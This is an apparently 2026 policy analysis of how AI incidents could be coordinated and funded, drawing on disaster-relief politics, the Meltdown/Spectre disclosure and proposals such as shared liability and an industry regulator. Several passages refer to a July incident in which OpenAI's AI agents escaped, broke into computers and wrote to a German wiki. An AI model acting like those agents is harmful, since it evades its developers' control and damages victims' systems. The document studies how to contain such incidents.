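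More recent evidence is mostly individual career moves. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who set up Britain's AI Safety Institute when he was prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft the same year. Scott Kupor, now a vice-chair of the Super Intelligence Force, moved in the other direction, from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in several AI companies.

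None of these moves shows that anyone changed a decision to help a past or future employer. People who have worked on both sides may also be better at their jobs, and Kupor has publicly favoured verifying companies' compliance. But the hope of a job can affect officials' decisions. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them.

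Limits on later employment could reduce this temptation. US law bars former officials from representing a company before the government on a specific matter they personally worked on, but it generally doesn't stop them from joining the company and advising it privately. A separate rule bars certain officials responsible for contracts worth more than $10 million from accepting pay from the contractor for a year. That rule might not apply if an inducement fund awarded grants instead of contracts, so the law creating the fund should cover both.

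Britain's approach is less strict. The government's advisory committee on such appointments told Sunak not to lobby ministers on the companies' behalf for two years after leaving office, but had no legal power to punish him if he did.

A strict limit on taking industry jobs after leaving could make it hard for the coordinator to hire good staff. Someone who could earn $1 million at a developer might accept $200,000 for two years of public service, but not if the law then kept them out of the industry for another two. A better rule might apply only to officials who approve orders or payments, and bar them from joining an affected company for a year after they leave. The government could pay them during that year, which would cost $1 million for five officials at $200,000 each.

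### Politicians and the publication of awards

Politicians steered part of the Deepwater Horizon response too. Early in the spill, the White House budget office refused to let government scientists publish their worst-case estimates of the flow, according to PBS's *Government Underestimated, Underreported Oil Spill Size* (2010). Whatever the office's reasons, the refusal, like BP's concealment, kept the public from learning how large the spill might be.

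In late May, as public criticism grew, President Obama promised to triple the number of people and the resources involved. Coast Guard responders believed they were already using everything they had, but they increased their numbers and regularly reported their progress toward that goal. National staff thought they had to buy every oil-skimming vessel they could find, even though responders at the scene said they had enough.

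This can be legitimate, because voters elect a president to make such decisions, and officials who never listened to politicians would be unaccountable. It becomes capture if a politician repeatedly uses the response for personal or party advantage at the public's expense. An AI coordinator who reported directly to the president, as Clayton does, could have trouble resisting such a politician.

For each payment, the coordinator could publish the recipient, the amount, the reason and the name of the official who approved it. Ministers and presidents could still give instructions about payments, but would have to put them in writing for later publication. A politician would then find it harder to reward an ally secretly, and competitors could object if one firm kept winning the work.

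But recipients could use published payments as a starting point for demanding more, and attackers might learn from a detailed reason for a payment which systems were still vulnerable. The coordinator could publish amounts immediately and withhold names and technical details until the repairs were finished. Congress or an inspector general would need to see the full record from the start, or officials could keep an embarrassing payment secret by never declaring the repairs complete.

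## How could the money distort priorities?

Even an honest coordinator with its own engineers could spend an inducement fund badly. The fund changes what developers, victims and officials gain from their choices, and each group could act sensibly in its own interest while leaving the public worse off. Most of the evidence comes from American disaster relief.

### Less care before an incident

*Moral hazard* means taking less care because someone else will bear part of the loss. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of an incident that would cost it 100. A precaution costing 4, such as a stronger barrier around its test environment, would cut that chance to 5%. The developer takes the precaution because it lowers the expected loss from 10 to 5, which saves more than the precaution costs.

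Now suppose a fund would cover 40% of the loss. An incident would cost the developer only 60, so the precaution is worth 3 to it and it no longer pays the 4. By skipping the precaution, the developer gains 1 but raises the fund's expected bill from 2 to 4. In general, if a precaution costs *k* and cuts the chance of a loss *L* by *d*, and the fund covers a share *s* of the loss, the developer takes the precaution when

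(1 − *s*) × *d* × *L* ≥ *k*.

In this example, the developer stops taking care once the fund covers more than 20%.

A developer that doesn't have to compensate its victims already takes too little care, because it ignores their losses. If a fund also covered some of the developer's own losses, the developer would take even less care.

The moral hazard is probably small for the largest developers, since even a $100 million fund would cover little of their losses. It could be larger for a small hosting company deciding whether to pay for better security, since the fund might cover most of its clean-up bill. Paying an organisation to help with somebody else's incident creates much less moral hazard, because the helper still bears the losses when its own systems fail.

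### Response before prevention

Officials may also neglect prevention because they get little credit for it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in more than 3,000 American counties. They controlled for lasting differences between counties and national swings in each election.

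The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on votes. Relief won votes only when it went directly to recipients such as farmers and households, not when it paid for shared work such as clearing debris.

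Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimated that an extra dollar of preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in total. The margin of error on the $7 estimate runs from about $2 to $13, and the $15 estimate also depends on assumptions about interest rates and how quickly flood defences and similar projects wear out. Both are averages, so the next project might do less good than earlier ones.

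Later research casts doubt on the idea that voters don't want prevention. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20% wanted the reverse. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for either prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention improved a governor's rating 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

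People may answer surveys more generously than they vote, but Gilens and colleagues also found 11 referendums on disaster prevention that state legislatures had put on the ballot. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all referendums that legislatures put on the ballot over a similar period. With only 11 cases, the difference means little, but the results suggest that prevention was no less popular than other causes.

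These findings are compatible with Healy and Malhotra's. Voters may want prevention but rarely hear about it, whereas relief follows an event already in the news. Survey respondents, by contrast, knew exactly what each governor had done. An AI coordinator would have the same difficulty as governors, because it could not identify which hospitals its drills had kept safe, though it could name those it had rescued. It could earn some credit by publishing what each drill found and what organisations then fixed. According to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short thinks voters are unlikely to object to prevention spending if officials explain why it is needed and do not waste the money.

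The same lack of visibility could distort choices between incidents. Suppose $1 million could either restore a famous shopping site a day sooner, saving $2 million, or help 50 small clinics replace stolen passwords, preventing $10 million of fraud. The clinics should come first, but the shopping site would get more news coverage. Healy and Malhotra cite research by Besley and Burgess, which found that Indian politicians responded more strongly to crises where the media were more active. Healy and Malhotra could not test this explanation themselves because their data did not measure news coverage.

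A coordinator could limit this by writing down a rough estimate of the harm that each large payment would prevent. The estimates would often be wrong, but an official who chose the shopping site would at least have to explain the choice. The coordinator should also be willing to pay for shared tools, such as a program that searches any company's logs for signs of the same agents, because these may help more victims than individual grants.

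### Pressure over declarations

A declaration that releases money gives victims and contractors a reason to exaggerate an incident. If the declaration also exposes a developer to orders and bad publicity, the developer has a reason to play the incident down. The official deciding whether to make the declaration may care about an election, a friendly company or the embarrassment of having missed earlier warnings.

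American disaster declarations have created similar pressures. *Governors as Opportunists* (Gasper and Reeves, 2010) argues that governors take advantage of their states' electoral importance when they ask the president for help. The president has wide discretion over these requests because the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law, requires only that a disaster be too severe for the state to handle alone.

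*The Political Economy of FEMA Disaster Payments* (Garrett and Sobel, 2003) concluded that politics rather than need explained nearly half of all disaster relief. The study covered the 50 states from 1991 to 1999 and used insurance claims and Red Cross aid to allow for the size of each disaster. States that mattered more to the president's re-election got more disaster declarations, and states with members on the congressional committees overseeing FEMA got more money.

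In *Political Disaster* (2011), Reeves covered a longer period, 1981 to 2004, and used insurers' estimates of damage. He measured a state's competitiveness by how close its last three presidential elections had been, on average. A highly competitive state could expect twice as many disaster declarations as an uncompetitive one, but only after the Stafford Act widened the president's discretion in 1988. A single declaration gained a president more than one percentage point in a statewide vote.

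The timing suggests, but does not prove, that discretion made the politics worse. Ronald Reagan left office two months after the Act passed, so Reeves could not rule out that the change reflected a difference between presidents. His result also depended on averaging several elections. When he used only the latest election, or experts' lists of battleground states, he generally found no significant effect.

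Other researchers have found less bias or none. Reeves cites a study by Sylves and Búzás, covering 1953 to 2003, in which a state's partisanship did not significantly affect whether the president approved its request. Williamson (2017) concluded that presidents do not consider electoral value when they provide relief. Even Reeves told Harvard Magazine, in *The Politics of Disaster*, that need was by far the best predictor of a declaration and that politics mattered in marginal cases.

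*Disastrous Discretion* (Schneider and Kunze, 2025) supports that view. It studied every hurricane that struck the United States from 1965 to 2018. After medium-strength hurricanes, areas governed by the president's party received up to twice as many disaster declarations as other areas. The paper found no such bias after very weak or very strong hurricanes. It attributed 8.3% of relief spending, about $400 million a year, to this bias.

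That is far below "nearly half", although the two figures measure different things. Schneider and Kunze studied only hurricanes and party loyalty, so they could have missed favours to swing states. Their method is probably more reliable, because where a hurricane lands is close to random. An AI coordinator should therefore expect the most political pressure over moderate incidents, where a reasonable official could decide either way.

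Politics can also influence the evidence before it reaches the person who decides. After a governor asks for help, FEMA staff normally assess the damage and list the counties that may need federal aid. Farkas and Kim (2025), in *Bureaucracy and Political Bias*, compared these lists for 133 floods with a computer model's estimates of river flow, which officials could not influence. After an average flood, a county one standard deviation less favourable to the president was 4 percentage points less likely to be on the list, but this bias disappeared in the worst floods.

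Much of the bias in the final aid seems to have come from this assessment, before the president took part. The bias was significantly smaller when a career civil servant, rather than a political appointee, oversaw the assessment. The staff may have anticipated what the president wanted without being ordered to favour anyone. The study covers only floods that the president declared disasters, so it cannot measure bias in the requests he refused.

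Refusals are hard to judge from outside. According to The American Prospect (2026), a watchdog group counted 27 requests that the Trump administration had rejected after extreme weather: 17 from Democratic states, five from Republican states and five from tribal governments. The count looks suspicious, but it leaves out how many requests each group made and how bad the damage was. Rumbach suggests in *A New Politics of Federal Disaster Declarations?* that the administration may have raised its thresholds to make states pay more, and he calls the denial letters "frustratingly vague". An AI coordinator should publish specific reasons when it refuses to declare an incident, because a record of payments alone would not show whom it had turned away.

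### Emergency money and ordinary bills

In years without a major incident, officials may start spending an emergency fund on everyday costs. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays for the development of vaccines and drugs for public health emergencies, is part of a larger preparedness office in the US health department. A whistleblower reported that this office had been taking BARDA's money since the 2010 financial year.

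The health department's inspector general investigated and partly confirmed the allegations. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2021), an independent agency that handles whistleblowers' disclosures, sent the findings to the president. The preparedness office had used BARDA's research money to pay for office furniture removal, news subscriptions, legal services and the salaries of people who did not work for BARDA. Staff called the practice the "Bank of BARDA". It lasted about a decade, although several BARDA officials objected.

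The inspector general found that the office had broken the law requiring agencies to spend money only on the purposes Congress chose. There was no estimate of the total misused, but evidence indicated that about $25 million to $26 million was improperly taken as recently as the 2019 financial year. Between 2007 and 2016, the office also failed to adequately report $517.8 million of administrative spending to Congress, and it could not show that this money had gone to its intended purposes. Some of that spending may have been legitimate.

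This happened because the preparedness office had bills to pay and BARDA had money, not because a company had captured anyone. An AI coordinator's fund could also end up paying for other work, especially because it would often be unclear whether an expense belonged to the fund. For example, an engineer hired to trace escaped agents might work on the department's ordinary cybersecurity during quiet months. That is sensible, but the department should pay for the work from its own budget.

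### Safeguards and the first day

Most safeguards against these distortions work before an incident or after it, so they need not delay the first payments.

| Safeguard | Main distortion it reduces | Effect on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering costs from the responsible party | Less care by developers | No delay to payments, but a developer may call later |
| Fixed rates | Favouritism in the size of payments | Faster, because nobody has to negotiate |
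| Different people declaring and spending | Declarations made to release money | Slower, unless small payments can begin first |
| Caps | Less care and overspending | None, unless the first day's costs reach the cap |
| Expiry dates | Drift to ordinary bills | None |
| A reserved share for prevention | Neglect of prevention | None, although less cash is available |
| Audit afterwards | Drift and careless payments | Almost none, if officials keep brief records |

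Cost recovery is the best answer to moral hazard. If the developer in the example had to repay everything the fund gave it, the precaution would be worth 5 again. If it had an even chance of having to repay, it would expect to bear 80 of the loss of 100, and the precaution would be worth 4, exactly what it costs. Recovery would therefore change this developer's decision only if it were more likely than not.

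A developer that expects a bill may delay reporting an incident. The coordinator could reduce this problem by not charging for the first assessment, as with oil spills. Deciding how much each of several developers owes could also take years, so the fund would need enough money to cover costs in the meantime. Officials who expect others to pay also have less reason to economise, so the law should let them recover only reasonable costs.

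If the fund has covered an innocent host's losses, recovering the money from a developer does not make the host more careful. The host could bear a small share of the losses. In the example, the precaution would still be worthwhile if the fund covered 20% of the loss, but a host with little cash might then be unable to join the response. It would be better for the fund to pay fully for urgent work that helps others and only partly for the host's own repairs.

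A cap also limits moral hazard. If the fund covered 40% of the developer's loss of 100 but never paid more than 10, the developer would still bear 90. The precaution would then be worth 4.5 to the developer, who would take it. A cap set too low could stop the response halfway, so somebody must be able to raise it quickly.

Fixed rates leave officials less room for favouritism. Farkas and Kim found no significant political bias in aid for removing debris, but did find it in aid for "protective measures", where officials probably had more discretion. This fits the idea that standard payments for easily defined work are harder to manipulate. Garrett and Sobel point out that the Stafford Act prohibits using arithmetic formulas to decide a region's relief. According to The American Prospect, a council that the Trump administration set up to reform FEMA has proposed new formulas for calculating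 payments. But a formula can still distort priorities. If an AI fund paid an organisation for each server it searched, the organisation might search the easy servers first.

Having different people declare an incident and spend the money offers limited protection against political influence. Garrett and Sobel found that politics seemed to affect both disaster declarations, which the president controlled, and relief spending, much of which FEMA allocated. The division may have given politicians two places to apply pressure. *The Political Economy of FEMA*, a follow-up study, found that states represented on the oversight committees no longer got more money after FEMA joined the Department of Homeland Security, but politically important states still got more declarations. Reducing political influence at one stage may therefore leave it unchanged at the other.

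Farkas and Kim's results suggest that who assesses the incident matters more than who declares it. A career official with technical training could write a short assessment, and a minister could then make the declaration. The two steps could take most of a day, which is another reason to allow small payments before a declaration.

Expiry dates would have made it harder to keep the Bank of BARDA running for ten years, but they can encourage officials to spend leftover money before they lose it. The coordinator could avoid this by returning unspent money to a reserve for later incidents. After the expiry date, it could still pay for work it had already ordered but could not order anything new.

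Reserving part of the fund for prevention would offset the temptation to spend it on visible rescues. If the law set aside 20% of a $100 million fund, the coordinator would have $20 million for drills, shared tools and contact lists. But BARDA's money was also meant for preparedness, and "preparedness" can describe almost any government expense. The law should therefore list what the reserved money can buy and exclude precautions inside a rich developer's own systems, which the developer can afford.

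The BARDA payments continued for years before a whistleblower's complaint led to an investigation. The health department then planned to let the preparedness office hire the accountants who would examine that office's spending, but later gave the job to another office to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. The law should require an audit of an AI fund's spending within a fixed time after each incident, by an auditor whom the coordinator does not choose. On the first day, officials would only need to record whom they paid, how much and for what.

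### The case for discretion

Funding rules written in advance may exclude an incident that later occurs. A fund limited to released models would not have covered the July attack on Hugging Face, and one limited to break-ins would not cover a case in which a model helped someone make a biological weapon. Legislators could add both cases now, but the next serious incident may be a kind nobody has thought of.

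Of the 914 disaster declarations that Reeves counted between 1981 and 2004, 14 were not directly about the weather, including those for the attacks on the World Trade Center in 1993 and 2001 and the power cuts of 2003. A formula based on wind speed or flood damage would have excluded all 14, but the president could act because the law was vague. Reeves also notes that discretion allows a president to respond quickly to events that need immediate, large-scale action.

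Some discretion is easier to accept because political bias seems to be weakest in the most severe disasters, where the need is obvious and many people are watching. In some extreme disasters, the president can skip FEMA's damage assessment. Skipping it may do little harm, but that is only a plausible guess, because Farkas and Kim did not study declarations made this way.

A coordinator needs more freedom over which incidents to help with than over how much to pay. It could pay the same fixed rates for engineers' time whether or not anyone had foreseen the incident. For incidents outside the written criteria, the law could let it spend a limited amount, say $5 million, after giving a written reason. This permission would expire after 30 days unless legislators extended it, so an emergency exception would not become a permanent use of the fund.

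## Could the work be coordinated without a single official or a fund?

Creating a coordinator with money to spend would take a new law, a regular budget and several safeguards. Organisations might manage with less by relying on a trusted intermediary that has no power, filing their response plans in advance, paying for an industry body under public supervision, or sharing liability for one another's disasters. Software companies have used intermediaries for decades, so the evidence on them is the strongest.

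### A trusted intermediary

Researchers who find a security flaw in a product usually tell its maker privately, give it time to prepare a fix and then publish the details. This practice is called *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*. It works well with one researcher and one company but is much harder when many companies' products share the flaw, because the first company to release a fix also reveals the flaw to anyone who wants to attack the other companies' customers.

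The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University, specialises in these harder cases. According to its *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, it brings together the person who reported the flaw, the maker of the faulty component and the companies that use it, and checks that the public gets correct information. It cannot order a company to fix anything. Its main leverage is its policy of normally publishing a flaw 45 days after the first report, even if no fix is ready.

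In 2017, companies handled a very large case without CERT/CC. Meltdown and Spectre were flaws in the design of almost all modern processors that let an attacker read passwords and other secrets from a computer's memory. Researchers at Google and elsewhere reported them to the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June, and the chipmakers decided who else should know. Art Manion, who managed vulnerability analysis at CERT/CC, told the US Senate that the process had been "reasonably successful" (*Written Testimony of Art Manion*, 2018). Rival companies had cooperated, and large cloud and software providers had protected many users at once.

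The chipmakers were nevertheless late in telling several important organisations. They assumed that Google's researchers had informed Google's own incident response team, which heard only 45 days later, according to TechTarget's *Lessons learned from Meltdown and Spectre disclosure process* (2018). Nobody included web browsers in the work until late October, when Microsoft showed that attackers could exploit the flaws through them. Red Hat, which maintains a widely used version of the Linux operating system, received official notice at the end of November.

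The US government fared worse. The news broke on 3 January 2018, about a week before the companies had planned to publish. According to MeriTalk, only IBM reported contacting the government before then, and no company asked CERT/CC for help. CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles* reports that Intel had already told the Chinese companies Alibaba and Lenovo. Intel said it had planned to tell the government but the news came out first. It also said it had seen no sign that anyone was exploiting the flaws (MacRumors, 2018).

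Several early fixes were faulty, including one for Windows that let any user take complete control of the computer. Manion blamed the complexity of the technology and, in some cases, a lack of time to prepare.

CERT/CC would probably have told more organisations sooner. Manion accepted that this makes leaks more likely, but he knew of only a few in tens of thousands of cases over 30 years. He had an interest in arguing this because the companies had bypassed CERT/CC, but the companies' own staff described similar problems. For five months, most information passed through the chipmakers, who rarely talked to one another. In early November, the chipmakers, the researchers and a few affected companies met in person, and Microsoft's Eric Doerr said collaboration improved by an order of magnitude. He was surprised that Google had explained one of its fixes to competitors. An official with the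 authority to convene the companies could have called that meeting in June.

AI developers are only starting to build a similar system. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 ways of reporting AI flaws and found that only eight involved coordination with other organisations. Someone who finds a flaw in several developers' models may have to fill in a separate form for each, and the forms range from seven fields to 53. The researchers built a form that can send one report to several developers, hosts and coordinators. One recipient is CERT/CC, whose specialists can arrange disclosure among the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. The system only appeared in mid-2026, so it is too early to know whether it speeds up repairs.

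Disclosure deals with flaws, which are only part of an incident. On 6 July, OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw in JFrog's package server, as good practice recommends. But that practice gave OpenAI no reason to warn Hugging Face, which did not make the server. Months of secrecy may suit a flaw that nobody is exploiting, but agents already breaking into computers require a response within hours. CERT/CC could have matched Hugging Face's evidence with OpenAI's if both companies had contacted it, but it could not have made either do so.

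An intermediary that gives no orders and awards no money is a poor target for capture, but it depends on companies' goodwill, so it might keep their secrets for too long.

### Plans filed in advance

Mengesha proposes a *Scenario Response Registry*, in which a public authority would maintain a library of scenarios chosen by an independent technical panel with rotating membership. For each scenario, developers, cloud hosts, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file an "if-then" plan setting out what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority could publish the scenarios but restrict access to the plans, which might reveal weaknesses.

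Suppose a developer's plan for escaped agents relies on its cloud host to disconnect them within an hour, but the host's plan gives customers a day to object. Anyone who compared the two plans would see the conflict. Without the registry, the developer might not discover it until an attack.

Once organisations had resolved such conflicts, each could act without waiting for instructions, which might be faster than relying on a coordinator. The registry would also be cheap. Mengesha thinks a basic version needs only a set of scenarios, willing participants, regular exercises and a body to review the plans. It could start in one country or among a few developers and connect with other registries later if their procedures were compatible.

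The bonds that companies would forfeit for failing to act are a weaker part of the design, because somebody would have to decide whether an event had met the trigger in a company's plan. In early July, OpenAI's staff would probably have said that nothing had. Companies would also lose their bonds only for breaking promises, so they could protect their money by promising little. Mengesha's proposal to reward companies for better plans should reduce this problem, but it would also give them more reason to influence the reviewers' scores.

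Mengesha acknowledges that companies might try to keep some threats out of the library, while officials might add threats that expand their own powers. Rotating the panel's members would make it harder for a company to build lasting influence over them. Rotation would help less if most qualified candidates had worked for the same few developers.

He also warns that organisations might mistake a filed plan for adequate preparation. The plans would be least useful in an incident nobody had imagined, which is when a coordinator with some discretion would be most valuable.

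### An industry-funded body

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body, regulates American brokers. Brokers fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. A brokerage generally has to belong to FINRA to deal with the public, so FINRA can punish firms that break its rules.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in July 2026. Its board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives, and most of its money would probably come from industry (Hassabis, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*). At first, developers would volunteer their most capable models for review up to 30 days before release. Later, they would have to pass the review to release a model in the United States. The body would also work with developers on critical vulnerabilities that emerged after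 release, and could coordinate a slowdown in development if the danger became serious enough.

Hassabis focused mainly on testing models, but such a body could also be a strong coordinator. Its staff would already know the leading models, and its rules could require members to preserve logs and lend engineers to victims. A developer that needed the body's approval to release its next model would be reluctant to refuse. The body could also easily afford a response fund. A 0.1% levy on revenue would raise about $108 million a year from OpenAI and Anthropic alone, at their revenue rates in the third quarter of 2026.

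Its reach would be narrower than a public coordinator's. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, such as those from start-ups and universities, and most hosts, software vendors and victims would presumably not be members. Its staff might also be slow to admit how serious an incident was if the body had approved the model that caused it.

The largest members would provide much of the body's money and expertise, making it highly exposed to capture. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, argues that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, worries more about a regulator under White House control and prefers independent standards and audits. Both dangers are real, and which is greater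 depends on whether the supervising agency is independent of the president.

For a few days in July, the idea seemed to be advancing quickly. Hassabis hoped the body would be working before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk praised his plan. Three days after Hassabis published it, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy).

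The new regulator would have reported to the SEC, the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies (Fortune, 2026). But it was unclear who would fund the regulator or how the SEC would oversee AI companies, according to the Bloomberg report in Claims Journal. Developers also disagreed about the model to follow. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block releases from the start (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

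No such body appears to exist yet. The September accord leaves each company to arrange its own controls and audits, and has no formal enforcement mechanism (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). So far, the administration has adopted self-regulation without the shared body or public supervisor that would have made it more credible.

### Shared liability

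*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes giving developers a financial reason to help one another. If one developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other leading developers would cover the rest. Each would pay in proportion to its riskiness, which a formula could estimate from factors such as computing power and AI revenue. American insurers already have a similar arrangement for paying policyholders when an insurer fails.

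Suppose another developer, Dogwood, causes $50 billion of damage but can pay only $20 billion. Alder, Birch and Cedar have to cover the remaining $30 billion, with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. Each could spend $5 million to lend engineers who would reduce the damage by $20 million. Alder would save $10 million and Birch $6 million, so both would help. Cedar would save only $4 million, so it would refuse, even though its help would prevent four times as much damage as it cost.

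A developer with a share *w* of the excess damages has a reason to help when *w* × *r* ≥ *c*, where *r* is the reduction in damage and *c* is the cost of helping. Shared liability therefore increases a developer's private benefit from helping without any payment from a fund. It could also lead developers to monitor one another before an incident and share safety tools. But it would not eliminate free-riding, because each developer would still receive only part of the benefit of its own work.

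The incentive disappears in smaller incidents. If Dogwood could pay for all the damage itself, its rivals would save nothing by helping. OpenAI could presumably have covered the damage from the July attack, so the rule would have given other developers no reason to help Hugging Face.

Friedman considers making rivals pay before the responsible developer runs out of money, partly because that developer might be best able to prevent further harm. This would increase moral hazard. He suggests treating the rivals' payments as loans the responsible developer must repay, and restricting its access to government grants.

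The rule could also discourage developers from sharing evidence. Alder would want to limit the damage during the incident, but afterwards it could save up to $15 billion if the victims lost in court, so it might tell its engineers to write down as little as possible. Friedman acknowledges that his proposal depends on effective liability law, because developers have little to fear if courts rarely find them liable. A coordinator that secured the logs early would make shared liability work better.

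Shared liability would cost the government little. Developers might lobby over the formula, but they would have no discretionary payments to influence. But shared liability would not cover hosts and software maintainers, who often have the least money to spend on a response.

### Do standing relationships matter more than a named head?

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) compares the responses to three earlier crises. One was WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. In May 2017, it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Private companies led the early response, coordinating with the recently created National Cyber Security Centre. They shared information through informal contacts, which Chatham House considers agile and effective.

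This is only limited evidence that relationships can coordinate a response. An independent researcher stopped the program from spreading that evening by buying a domain name, so no company had to give anything up. Some hospital trusts had also shut down their systems because central advice had not reached them in time. Britain later centralised its response to cyber crises.

Authority mattered more in the financial crisis of 2007–08, when central banks and finance ministries used emergency powers to support banks. They could act quickly because the institutions and expertise already existed. During COVID-19, by contrast, the World Health Organization declared an emergency but could not enforce a common response, and governments largely chose their own.

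The three crises differ too much to separate the effect of relationships from that of authority. Chatham House also focused more on how crises change international governance than on how quickly responders contain the damage. It recommends both standing channels between experts and emergency powers that governments agree on in advance (Chatham House).

Relationships probably matter more than a named head while organisations are working out what has happened. Engineers are more willing to share an uncertain finding with somebody they know, and the companies that fixed Meltdown and Spectre found later variants easier to handle because of the contacts they had made. A named head matters more when one organisation has to accept a large loss for everyone else's benefit. Everyone at the meeting in November 2017 wanted the processors fixed, so it doesn't show whether a company would withdraw a profitable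 product out of goodwill.

### Which arrangement suits which incident?

The table compares the four alternatives with a coordinator that has both directive authority and an inducement fund. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Arrangement | Speed | Reach | Cost to the public | Exposure to capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funded coordinator | Hours, if it has prepared | Any organisation under its country's law, and others it can pay | High | High without safeguards |
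| Trusted intermediary | Hours to share a warning; often months to agree on fixes | Anyone willing, in any country | Low | Low |
| Filed plans | Potentially immediate for expected incidents | Those that file | Low | Moderate |
| Industry-funded body | Hours, if it has prepared | Mainly large developers | Low | High |
| Shared liability | Immediate incentive, but slow payment | Leading developers | Low | Low to moderate |

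The intermediary is the best choice for a flaw that nobody is yet exploiting and that every affected company wants to fix. A coordinator would add little in that case, and companies might share less with an official who could punish them. Filed plans are better when responders can foresee an incident and must coordinate their actions, as when a developer depends on a host to disconnect its agents.

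An industry-funded body makes most sense if large developers can contain the incident on their own and legislators will not pay for a public coordinator. Shared liability is most useful for catastrophes that would bankrupt the responsible party, and would probably do more to prevent them than to organise the response. A funded coordinator is better than either during a live attack if an essential organisation refuses to help or cannot afford to.

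Arrangements that do not depend on one country's law are better suited to incidents that cross borders. Manion doubted that a single global coordinator could handle nearly every disclosure involving many companies, and suggested a more formal network of national coordinators. CERT/CC already works with counterparts in Japan, Finland and the Netherlands. Each coordinator in such a network could use its powers and money at home and share evidence with the others. When OpenAI's agents wrote to the German wiki, an American coordinator could have dealt with OpenAI while a German one paid the moderator for their time.

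The members would need to settle the terms before an incident. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which governments needed to cooperate across borders but negotiated too slowly during the crisis. They also depended on whatever information the developer chose to share. Chatham House suggests drafting agreements in advance, as the United States did with limits on certain greenhouse gases years before other countries were ready to adopt them in 2016. It also suggests rapid-response teams drawn from allied countries' AI safety institutes.

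A network of allies would leave out China, whose developers may have the same flaws in their models. The chairman of the Senate committee raised concerns about Huawei's ties to the Chinese government after learning that the company had heard about Meltdown and Spectre before the public did. An American official might therefore hesitate to warn a Chinese developer about a shared flaw, even if the developer's AI agents could attack American companies. An independent intermediary could pass on the warning more easily, if both governments allowed it.
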